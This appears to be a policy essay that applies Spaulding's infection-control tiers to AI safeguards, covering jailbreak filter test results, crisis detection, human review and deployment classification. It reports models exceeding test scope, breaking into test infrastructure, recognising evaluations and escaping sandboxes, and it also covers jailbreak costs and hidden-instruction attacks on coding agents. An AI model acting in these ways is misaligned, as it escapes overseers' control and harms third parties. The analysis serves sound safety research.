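Putting a chatbot in too strict a tier can leave people worse off, unlike overtreating an instrument, because the simplest strict safeguard is to refuse to answer. Page Gardner, who founded Innovating for the Public Good, argues that AI systems that can't get simple voting facts right shouldn't provide them. The political scientist Yamil Velez, who is more hesitant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it is important to ask what the alternative is, since most voters won't spend hours in a county clerk's office. Velez also said that the tools are becoming more accurate.

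Velez has the stronger argument for some questions. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and one expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. But a registration deadline has one right answer, which election offices publish, so people lose very little when a chatbot sends them to the official page. The harm from refusing depends on how good the next best source is, which varies from question to question within one product.

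Refusals can also affect some users more than others. In the voting test, questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

A milder form of this remedy seems more promising. A regulator could use the worst foreseeable uses to decide what a company must test, without restricting every conversation. The maker of a writing assistant would have to show how it responds to someone in crisis, even if the company advertises it only for emails. The company would bear most of the cost, and people drafting emails wouldn't notice a difference.

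### Raising safeguards within a conversation

A company can also try to recognize a sensitive conversation as it happens and respond more carefully from then on. It would then assign a tier to the conversation instead of the product. Spaulding's rule similarly classifies an ultrasound probe by how it is used.

OpenAI has been doing this since at least October 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model to recognize distress better and point people toward help. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update cut responses that fell short of the desired behavior by 65 to 80 percent. That improvement is large but relative. If, hypothetically, 40 percent of responses had fallen short before, 8 to 14 percent still would.

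The main difficulty is that the cases are so rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Both figures are invented and probably generous. Out of a million messages, using OpenAI's 0.05 percent:

- 500 messages contain such signs, and the detector flags 475 of them
- 999,500 messages don't, and the detector flags 9,995 of them

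Only 475 of the 10,470 flags are correct, or about one in 22. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If the chatbot answers more gently and mentions a crisis line, 21 unnecessary mentions do little harm, and the one that is needed might save a life. If the flag alerts a parent or sends a private conversation to a stranger for review, 21 false alarms do real damage. The system should therefore apply its lightest safeguards even on weak evidence and reserve intrusive ones for strong evidence.

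A shortage of reviewers also limits human review. At a billion messages a day, this detector would flag about 10.5 million. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

A single message often contains too little information to judge the risk. A question about the maximum dose of a common painkiller is routine from a parent with a feverish child and alarming from someone who described despair twenty minutes earlier. A detector therefore has to consider the whole conversation, and the company has to decide how long the extra care lasts. Maintaining it until the conversation ends is cautious, but a person who mentioned a funeral in passing may then find the assistant stilted for the next hour.

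The most thorough outside test of such safeguards is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 as a set of instructions, filters and settings rather than a separate model. These switch on when an account belongs, or seems to belong, to someone aged 13 to 17. The assessment compared more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its money from companies whose products it reviews.

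Some protections worked, including refusals of explicit sexual roleplay. After the launch, however, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

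OpenAI disputes the result about alerts. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), it told Reuters that a link to a parent's account can take hours to become active, so most of the tests probably ended before alerts were on. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none of the test accounts received a timely alert. OpenAI's explanation may account for many of the missing alerts, but not for the missed referrals, which depend on what ChatGPT writes in the conversation, or for the adult accounts that never switched.

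These failures show how much this remedy depends on accurate detection. ChatGPT has to infer both the user's age and the use from text, and when it infers wrongly, the user goes without the protection. That is a strong argument for giving everyone the safeguards that are easy to provide, such as good crisis referrals.

### Separate rules for companion chatbots

Some American states have passed laws specifically for chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a person. California requires this reminder every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors, along with a suggestion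 to take a break. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them.

New York's definition covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship, which is close to intended purpose. California's covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots and some video game characters. A general assistant that remembers past conversations and chats warmly could fall under California's definition while its maker denies that it fits New York's.

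A law that defines companions by their design doesn't cover people who find companionship in a product its maker sells for homework, and it gives makers a reason to avoid the word "companion". Defining companions by capability would cover those people, but it would also include nearly every good chatbot, so the law would no longer be a separate rule for companions.

It is also unclear how much a stricter rule should discourage companionship. Young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gault notes that the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to it. If lonely people turned to it, restricting companions would take something away from people who have little else. Users also differ in how much they value these relationships. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated theirs highly, compared with 12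 percent of the Poles.

The three-hour reminder, at least, is unlikely to matter much on a general assistant. OpenAI reported that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2 percent use it for more than three hours without stopping. OpenAI also said nearly half of the teenagers who saw one of its own break reminders stopped within five minutes. It did not compare these conversations with similar ones that had no reminder, many of which would also have ended within five minutes.

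The crisis procedure is the more valuable part of these laws, and it has little to do with companionship, since someone can mention suicide to a homework helper as easily as to a companion chatbot. A legislature could require the procedure for any chatbot that holds open-ended conversations with the public, and apply the rules on simulated affection only to products sold to provide it.

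## Do higher tiers bring safeguards that are known to work?

A law that requires every chatbot to have a procedure for users in crisis protects those users only if the procedure works. Likewise, any tier protects people only if the safeguards it requires work. Putting a scalpel in the top category helps the patient because sterilization reliably kills microbes, and a company has to show that its sterilizer does this before it can sell it to American hospitals.

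### How a manufacturer proves that a sterilizer works

Rutala summarizes a deliberately hard test that the FDA requires. The manufacturer puts a million spores of a highly resistant species in the part of the device that is hardest to sterilize, then runs only half of the normal cycle, which must kill every spore.

The half cycle lets the manufacturer estimate a failure rate far too low to observe. Under steady conditions, spores die at a roughly constant rate:

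survivors = starting number × 10^(−t/D)

Here t is the time in the sterilizer and D is the time it takes to kill 90 percent of the spores. If half a cycle kills a million spores, that is about a 6-log reduction, so a full cycle should achieve about 12, which corresponds to the one-in-a-million failure rate expected of sterilization. This calculation avoids the need to test millions of devices, but it assumes that spores die as fast in the second half of the cycle as in the first.

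Once the sterilizer is in use, hospital staff put packaged test spores in with some loads and check afterward whether any are still alive. This check confirms that the machine delivered its dose, but it can miss an instrument that was too dirty for the dose to work. Rutala describes tests of a hydrogen peroxide sterilizer in which all the packaged spores died, but a few spores survived on soiled wires that were very heavily contaminated.

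The FDA's general test, from guidance published in 1993, doesn't require any soil on the device, even though soil causes some low-temperature methods to fail. Rutala found that salt was the main cause. For endoscope sterilizers, the FDA also asks for evidence that a full cycle kills a million spores when soil is present, which is a 6-log reduction rather than a 12-log one.

The proof is weaker for high-level disinfection, the treatment for the middle tier. Rutala argues for replacing it with sterilization, partly because test spores can validate a sterilizer.

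### Do staff follow the instructions?

A proven method can still fail if staff skip steps. Cori Ofstead and colleagues (2010) found that staff completed every step for only 1.4 percent of endoscopes cleaned by hand, compared with 75.4 percent when a machine did the cleaning.

More recent evidence also points to poor compliance. *Novel water-based automated endoscope cleaning process vs conventional manual cleaning* cites FDA surveillance studies in which staff did more than 60 percent of manual cleaning tasks improperly. *Cost minimization analysis of nasopharyngoscope reprocessing in community practice* reports on a Canadian survey of practices that use nasopharyngoscopes, which doctors pass through the nose to examine the throat. Only 17 percent of respondents said their site followed every recommended step. All respondents did the disinfectant soak, but only 47 percent cleaned the scope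 with enzymes.

No published outbreaks have been linked to nasal endoscopes despite such lapses, probably because these endoscopes pick up so few microbes. Poor compliance is most dangerous where the margin of safety is already thin, as with gut endoscopes. At Rutala and Weber's own hospitals, anyone who reprocesses semicritical items must take a three-hour class and then a one-hour refresher every year.

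An AI safeguard therefore needs evidence both that it works when people use it properly and that they do use it properly. Most published numbers are about the first.

### Misuse filters

Filters that block help with weapons are the best-measured AI safeguards. Companies pay people to attack the filters, then count how often they succeed and how long it takes. The most serious result is a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

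*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four versions of Anthropic's filter. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk failure if it got more than five of the answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
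|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Reads each answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk failure took 30 hours to find, and no attack got all eight answers in that much detail. The filter would also have blocked only one in 2,000 ordinary queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

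The improvement over earlier versions is less certain than it appears in the table. At the previous generation's failure rate, testers would have found about 3.7 failures on average in 198,000 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The result also depends on who does the testing. Testers in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage version that gave answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

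Results from different years are also hard to compare. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated 4,720 hours of testing for the original filter, but with ten questions instead of eight.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, made a fairer comparison by running the same attacks on four companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a technique that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given field.

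| Model, July 2026 | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

Some of these models already have successors, so the ranking may have changed. The gap still shows that two companies can both say they have filters against weapons requests when one filter costs over a hundred times as much to beat as the other. Both companies would satisfy a rule that only requires a filter. The costs are also based on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

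The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to get past a model's safeguards. That time rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable. In spring 2026, its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Needing six hours of expert work would stop most people who act on impulse, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

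### Human review

Canada requires a human to make the final decision at its two highest levels, and the US government requires suitable human oversight for high-impact AI. To know how much protection this gives, a department would have to measure what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch and how often they overturn its correct answers.

Experiments in medicine suggest that reviewers miss many errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists who read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group dropped from 82 to 46 percent.

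*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases. Their diagnoses were 73 percent accurate without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them an explanation of the advice made no clear difference.

Clinicians may take more care with real patients than they did in these experiments, where nobody's health depended on the answers. But the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of the 40 main cases. A useful AI system would be wrong less often, so reviewers would have more reason to trust it and less practice at spotting its mistakes.

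Human review could be tested much as sterilizers are tested with spores. Airport screening software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A government department could add known errors to a reviewer's queue and remove them before they affected anyone. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the department would know their catch rate to within about 9 percentage points.

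That figure would also allow human review to be compared with Spaulding's treatments. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors achieves about half a log of reduction, and one who catches 90 percent achieves one log. One reviewer is therefore far weaker than any treatment in Spaulding's upper tiers, but human review can still be worthwhile because a mistaken benefit decision is easier to correct than an infection.

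### Testing before release

Testing a model doesn't make it safer unless somebody acts on the results, just as counting the microbes on a used endoscope doesn't disinfect it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyberattack filters used on Anthropic's public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

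That is 21 percent of runs, but there were so few runs that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. The result shows the behavior that the other safeguards would have to contain, but it doesn't predict how often customers would see it, because they use the model under different conditions. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in these tests.

A small test can find common failures but can't rule out rare ones. If none of n runs fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval), which is 7 percent after 43 clean runs. To show that the rate was below one in a million, AISI would need about three million clean runs. A sterilizer manufacturer needs far fewer because it knows how fast spores die and can extrapolate from half a cycle. AI developers can make a test harsher, but they have no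 equally dependable rule for turning the result into a failure rate in ordinary use.

Models also sometimes cheat on tests. AISI's July 2026 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cyber test that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable. The model being tested tried to get into the testing infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI detected cheating with an automated monitor that may miss some cases, so its counts are minimums. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that such behavior, which has become more common, could hide dangerous capabilities until after release.

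### Why AI has no test spore

Unlike spores in a sterilizer, people who attack AI filters change tactics when they are blocked. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back its model Claude Fable 5 with a new filter, after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. The new filter blocked that jailbreak technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The figure is reassuring about that technique, but attackers can look for others. A filter's measured strength can therefore decline even if nobody changes it, so a company has to keep testing it for as long as the model is in use.

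AI also has no equivalent of the standard organism used to test sterilization. A process that kills resistant spores will kill nearly everything else, but a filter that stops a very sophisticated attack may miss a simple one. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure AI safety.

FAR.AI has proposed a partial substitute called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of known attacks that other companies' filters already stop. Failing it is informative because the company could have used existing defenses. Passing tells us much less, and FAR.AI describes a good result on its tests as "not a certificate of safety". A regulator could reasonably require a pass before a system enters the market, but could not reasonably treat a pass as proof that a high-tier system is safe.

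A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic said little about how the behavior changed.

### Do stronger safeguards include the weaker ones?

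Sterilization does everything disinfection does, and some stricter AI safeguards likewise do everything the weaker ones do. If a filter gives each message a danger score and blocks those above 0.8, lowering the cutoff to 0.6 blocks the same messages and more.

But a stronger safeguard against one harm may do nothing about another. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about government testing, reports that testers needed about 5 hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The company had sensibly concentrated on the most dangerous requests, but a school that chose the model for its strong biological safeguards might wrongly assume that it was just as strict about harassment.

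Regulators can write each tier as an addition to the one below, as Canada mostly does, so that a department moving up a tier can't replace a filter with a human reviewer. This won't work for every safeguard, because some conflict with each other or with the system's purpose. Cutting off internet access would make a research assistant safer but nearly useless. Detailed records help investigators but create a store of private conversations that somebody could steal.

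Putting an AI system in a higher tier than it needs is safest when the higher tier adds testing or limits what the system can do, and riskiest when it replaces a weaker safeguard or makes the system refuse people who need help.

### Do the layers fail together?

Developers can reply that no single safeguard needs a pass mark, because a harmful output might have to get past several, such as safety training, a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer. A safety case, the structured argument that OpenAI hopes to use, can combine evidence about each safeguard. The reply has some support, since FAR.AI credits the strongest results on its leaderboard to more than a year of investment in layered defenses.

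How much the layers help depends on whether they miss the same things. For two layers:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

Suppose the first layer misses 10 percent of attacks, and so would the second if it worked alone.

| How the layers fail | Second layer misses, among attacks that passed the first | Both miss | Log reduction |
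|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 1% | 2 |
| Partly together | 50% | 5% | 1.3 |
| Always together | 100% | 10% | 1 |

Hospitals have seen layers of safeguards fail together. When they disinfected duodenoscopes twice, the second round probably missed the same crevices as the first. Poor cleaning also leaves both more microbes on the instrument and salt that makes a low-temperature sterilizer less effective.

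AI filters can share fewer errors if they work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues compared a detector that reads the protected model's internal activity with separate models that read the text. The errors of the detector and a separate model were less correlated than those of two separate models, and combining the two kinds stopped more attacks than a pair of separate models that used more compute. The comparison used about 7,000 stored exchanges, so it is weak evidence of how the combination would perform against attackers who adapt to it.

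Protection also depends on how a company connects its layers. In the final version of Anthropic's filter, a first stage that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent to a second stage. The second stage reduces the filter's compute use and false alarms, but it can't catch attacks that the first stage misses, so counting stages would overstate the protection.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), companies typically use one advanced model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If the written reasoning stops revealing what a model is doing, a human reading it will probably miss what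 the automated monitor misses.

Human reviewers are also less independent than they seem if they see the AI's answer first. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment did worst when the AI's suggestion was wrong, which is when a second layer is needed. A department could ask reviewers to decide before seeing the AI's answer, but this would lose much of the time the system was meant to save. Hard limits on permissions are more independent, because a block on payments works whether or not anyone notices the agent going wrong.

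Companies can measure how often safeguard layers fail together instead of assuming that they fail independently. They can collect the attacks that got past the first layer and count how many the second one stops, or switch off one layer at a time and test attacks against the rest. An extra layer usually helps even when its failures partly overlap with those of the others, unless people take less care because they expect another layer to catch their mistakes.

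## How would a Spaulding-style rule sort real AI deployments?

In an AI version of Spaulding's rule, the closest match for sterile tissue is serious harm that nobody can undo. A microbe in the bloodstream has already passed the body's barriers, and an AI system's mistake is likewise most dangerous when nobody can stop it. The rule in this table is an illustration, not a published standard.

| Tier | What the deployment can do | Minimum safeguards |
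|---|---|---|
| Critical | Cause serious harm that nobody can undo, with no effective check in between | Those for semicritical, plus hard limits on permissions and outside testing before use |
| Semicritical | Reach such harm only through a person or system that can stop it | Those for noncritical, plus regular tests of whether that check works |
| Noncritical | Make only errors that are minor or easy to reverse | A way for people to notice, report and correct errors |

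Serious harm might include death, lasting injury, the loss of a livelihood, a leak of private records or crippling damage to an organization. Somebody would have to decide what belongs on that list, and people would disagree about it.

Anyone applying this rule would assume that an AI system will eventually do the worst thing its permissions allow, just as hospitals assume that a used device is contaminated. A low error rate therefore wouldn't lower the system's tier. Someone unsure between two tiers could choose the higher one, because it includes all of the lower tier's safeguards.

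The rule also needs a secondary-contact clause, under which a deployment counts as touching whatever its output reaches through a person or system that normally passes the output on unchecked. For example, an agent that edits the supplier records used for automatic payments touches the company's money. A manager who approves 300 recommendations a day without reading them doesn't count as a check.

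A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion can also adopt the error they are supposed to catch. Infection Control Today's *MDRO Threat Mounts* describes a similar problem with endoscopes, in which a sterile tool becomes contaminated when it passes through a dirty channel.

### Eight deployments

| Deployment | Tier by contact | Likely class under the EU AI Act | Do capability thresholds matter? |
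|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that moves messages to a folder | Noncritical | Minimal risk | No |
| Tool that reads mammograms alongside a radiologist | Semicritical | High-risk | No |
| Tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter | Semicritical | High-risk | No |
| Public chatbot without tools | Semicritical | Transparency, possibly high-risk | Yes, if it runs on a leading model |
| Personal agent that emails and buys without asking | Critical | Transparency, possibly high-risk | A little |
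| Coding agent that can change live systems without approval | Critical | Usually minimal risk | Yes, for cyberattacks |
| Vulnerability-finding model for vetted defenders | Semicritical | Usually minimal risk | Yes, more than anything else |
| Research model isolated inside its developer | Noncritical | Outside the use-based tiers | Yes, more than anything else |

Only the spam filter is at the bottom on all three counts. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* gives spam filters as an example of minimal risk, and companies don't treat them as a weapons risk. But the filter's contact tier is low only because it moves messages to a folder instead of deleting them. Otherwise, a job offer could vanish without anyone knowing it had arrived. A fraudulent email that the filter misses is less of a concern because it would have reached the user without a filter too, although having a filter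 may make people trust their inbox more.

### Narrow tools with serious effects

Capability thresholds don't help with the mammogram tool, because its risk is missing a cancer rather than helping someone attack a power station. The AI Act does cover the tool. In RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, a lawyer named Lölfing cites software that flags disease on scans as an example of a high-risk system. He puts the boundary for high risk at roughly Class IIa, the second-lowest of the EU's four main classes of medical device, because devices in that class and above need an outside assessor's approval.

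The maker can't use the Act's exemptions for minor tasks either, because the European Commission applies them only to the uses listed in Annex III, not to regulated products. The details may still change before the rules start in August 2028. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make medical device law the main framework and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent.

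The mammogram tool ranks as serious under both contact and the Act, but only its contact tier depends on how the hospital uses it. If a radiologist reads every image, the tool is semicritical. If the hospital lets the tool clear images that no person looks at, the tool is critical, because a missed cancer affects the patient directly. It also matters whether radiologists read the image before seeing the tool's suggestion, because a wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced ones.

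For the job-ranking tool, the contact tier depends on whether recruiters open the applications at the bottom of the list. If they look only at the top five, nobody checks the rest, and under the secondary-contact clause the recruiter no longer counts in setting the tier. The European Commission describes a similar problem with background-check tools, where an employer may drop a "high risk" candidate before a person reviews the file. An employer could use its own records to count how often recruiters opened low-ranked applications.

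It is less clear that the harm is serious enough. Missing out on one job usually isn't a disaster, but fifty employers using the same tool could reject the same person for the same bad reason. A company looking only at its own deployment would miss this. The Commission avoids the problem by treating recruitment as a whole as the entry point to the labor market, so the tool is high-risk however many employers use it.

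### General assistants

The Council's page lists chatbots as limited risk, the tier with transparency duties. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts customer service chatbots among the systems with few or no duties. But a general assistant may be classed as high risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a maker presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising or examples promote them.

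If the final guidelines keep this passage, a chatbot sold as an assistant for any task could be high-risk from December 2027. The same chatbot could stay in the transparency tier if its maker clearly ruled out hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and the other listed uses in all its materials. The maker's marketing would then determine the legal class, although it is a poor guide to how much damage a wrong answer could do.

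The contact tier depends on whether the user can judge the answer. A user will probably notice if a soup recipe calls for a cup of salt, but may not notice an equally bad answer about chest pain, so the chatbot belongs in the critical tier for that conversation. Capability thresholds address a different danger, which is a user who wants the harm to happen and so won't act as a check.

The personal agent is critical by contact because it can send a private document to a stranger, which can't be undone. Most purchases are easier to reverse. The agent's tier depends on the most serious action it can complete without its owner's approval. With a $50 spending limit and approval required for every email, it would be semicritical.

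The European Commission counts a platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for consumers as high-risk, because the ranking affects the tradespeople's livelihoods. An AI agent that picks a plumber does much the same job for one customer, so a lawyer could argue that it is high-risk under EU rules because of its effect on plumbers, even though its access to the owner's email and bank card does not raise that issue.

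### A coding agent on live systems

A coding agent that can delete a company's customer database looks like a clear case for the top tier, and Liu and colleagues put coding assistants connected to live systems in theirs. The AI Act usually doesn't classify such an agent as high risk. Outside regulated products, the main high-risk category that could apply is critical infrastructure, which covers only components that directly protect people or property from physical harm. An EU country must also have formally identified the operator as critical. The European Commission includes a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center, but excludes systems that manage repair tickets or predict network load. Deleting a customer database wouldn't normally count, since it does no physical damage.

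The risk from an agent's contact with a company's data would depend largely on backups. If the company keeps copies that the agent can't reach, and has practiced restoring them, it may recover from a deleted database in an afternoon. But backups don't help with stolen data, so an agent that can read customer records and send them out stays critical.

If a programmer had to approve each change, the agent would be semicritical, but this approval may be a weak check. Liu and colleagues cite a controlled study in which developers with AI help wrote significantly less secure code but believed it was more secure. They also describe an attack, disclosed in March 2025, that used invisible characters to hide instructions for coding tools in configuration files, so a reviewer could read the whole file and see nothing wrong.

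Capability matters here because an agent that is good at repairing software is often good at breaking into it. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into carrying out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets.

### Dangerous models with few users

The contact rule does worst on the last two deployments in the table. A vulnerability-finding model gives a security team a list of flaws, and the team decides what to do with it, so the rule classes the model as semicritical. The model generally isn't high-risk under the AI Act, because the European Commission leaves tools used solely for cybersecurity out of the critical infrastructure category. Yet the underlying model may be one of the most dangerous in the world, and a company sorting by capability would put it in the top tier.

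The disagreement is over whether the vetted team is a check. The team is a good check against mistakes, because engineers can try to reproduce a reported flaw, but not against a member who wants to use the flaw. The provider would need to know whether the model can be restricted to the customer's own systems, and whether anyone would notice an insider using it on someone else's. OpenAI has argued that no single safeguard is enough because attack and defense techniques overlap, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, and it combines access controls with monitoring. A classification can also go out of date quickly. According to the same report, the success rate of OpenAI's models in hacking exercises rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent that November.

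The research model has no customers and is supposed to have no connection to the outside world. The contact rule therefore classifies it as noncritical and requires only a way to report errors. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that this classification is wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks.

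The tier depends on whether the isolation will hold against this particular model, which is hard to test safely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited use by staff in ways the company's earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests and monitoring before restoring it. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of this kind while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Smaller runs are a sensible way to learn about containment, but they can't show for certain how a more capable model will behave.

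### First repair: a grid of hazard and exposure

The contact rule fails on the research model because it considers exposure but not hazard. A grid can take account of both.

| Hazard | Isolated | Someone checks | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme: could harm many people at once | Semicritical | Critical | Critical |
| Serious: could do lasting harm to a person or organization | Noncritical | Semicritical | Critical |
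| Minor | Noncritical | Noncritical | Noncritical |

A model would count as extreme if it had reached one of its developer's capability thresholds, or if the developer couldn't rule that out.

The bottom two rows restate the contact rule, so the grid adds only that a deployment moves up one tier if its model is an extreme hazard, unless the deployment is already critical. The vulnerability finder becomes critical, and so does a public chatbot if it runs on a leading model. The research model becomes semicritical, so its developer would at least have to test the isolation. The mammogram and job-ranking tools stay in the same tiers.

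The grid differs slightly from the usual definition of risk. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Multiplying the two can make very different dangers look alike. To use invented figures, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person both equal 0.001 expected deaths. The grid would separate them by hazard. It also uses exposure instead of probability, because a company can list what a system is connected to but can rarely say how likely a disaster is.

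The extra sentence makes the rule harder to apply. Anyone with a list of permissions can apply the contact rule, but measuring an extreme hazard requires a laboratory, carries its own risks and still depends on judgment.

The grid also puts quite different deployments in the same tier. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the public version with filters and the vetted version without them would both be critical. The public version mainly needs good filters and the vetted version mainly needs good vetting, so a single minimum treatment for the tier would suit neither very well.

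### Second repair: moving hard-to-check systems up

The other repair comes from the argument over duodenoscopes. Rutala and colleagues wanted to reclassify them as critical mainly because of the tissue they reach, but also because some stay contaminated after proper reprocessing. The AI rule depends only on whether the protection works. A deployment moves up a tier if its current tier relies on a check or barrier that nobody has shown to work.

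The spam filter stays noncritical because its errors are minor whether or not anyone catches them. The mammogram tool moves up to critical, but a hospital could bring it back down with evidence about its radiologists. Suppose the standard is that they must catch at least 90 percent of the tool's errors. The hospital could mix old scans with known cancers into the radiologists' work, each with a wrong reading from the tool. If they caught 29 out of 29, that would be fairly strong evidence, because radiologists who caught only 90 percent would manage it less than 5 percent of the time:

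0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If they missed one, the hospital would need 46 planted scans to reach the same confidence. Either number seems manageable for a busy screening program.

The job-ranking tool is harder to test because nobody knows who the best applicant was. An employer could plant some obviously strong applications near the bottom of the list, but this wouldn't reveal subtler errors. The chatbot is harder still, since no company should give real users false medical answers to see whether they notice. The company would have to recruit volunteers, who may be more careful, or less worried, than someone with chest pain.

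This table shows where each repair, used alone, would put the eight deployments.

| Deployment | Contact rule | With the grid | With the hard-to-check rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Noncritical | Noncritical | Noncritical |
| Mammogram tool | Semicritical | Semicritical | Critical until tested |
| Job-ranking tool | Semicritical | Semicritical | Critical until tested |
| Public chatbot | Semicritical | Critical on a leading model | Critical until tested |
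| Personal agent | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Coding agent | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Vulnerability finder | Semicritical | Critical | Critical until tested |
| Research model | Noncritical | Semicritical | Semicritical until tested |

The hard-to-check rule is the better fix for the mammogram and job-ranking tools, where the weak point is a person who may trust the machine too much. It works poorly for the vulnerability finder, because a provider might prove that its monitoring catches most insiders, and the model would then drop back to semicritical while being just as dangerous. For the research model, the tests are suspect because the model may recognize them.

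Spaulding's rule has no similar way to move a device to a lower tier, so two hospitals with the same endoscope always put it in the same tier. Under the hard-to-check rule, the same mammogram tool could be critical in one hospital and semicritical in another, and its tier could change when experienced radiologists retire. The hospital would also have a reason to plant easy errors, so someone else would have to choose the scans and repeat the test from time to time.

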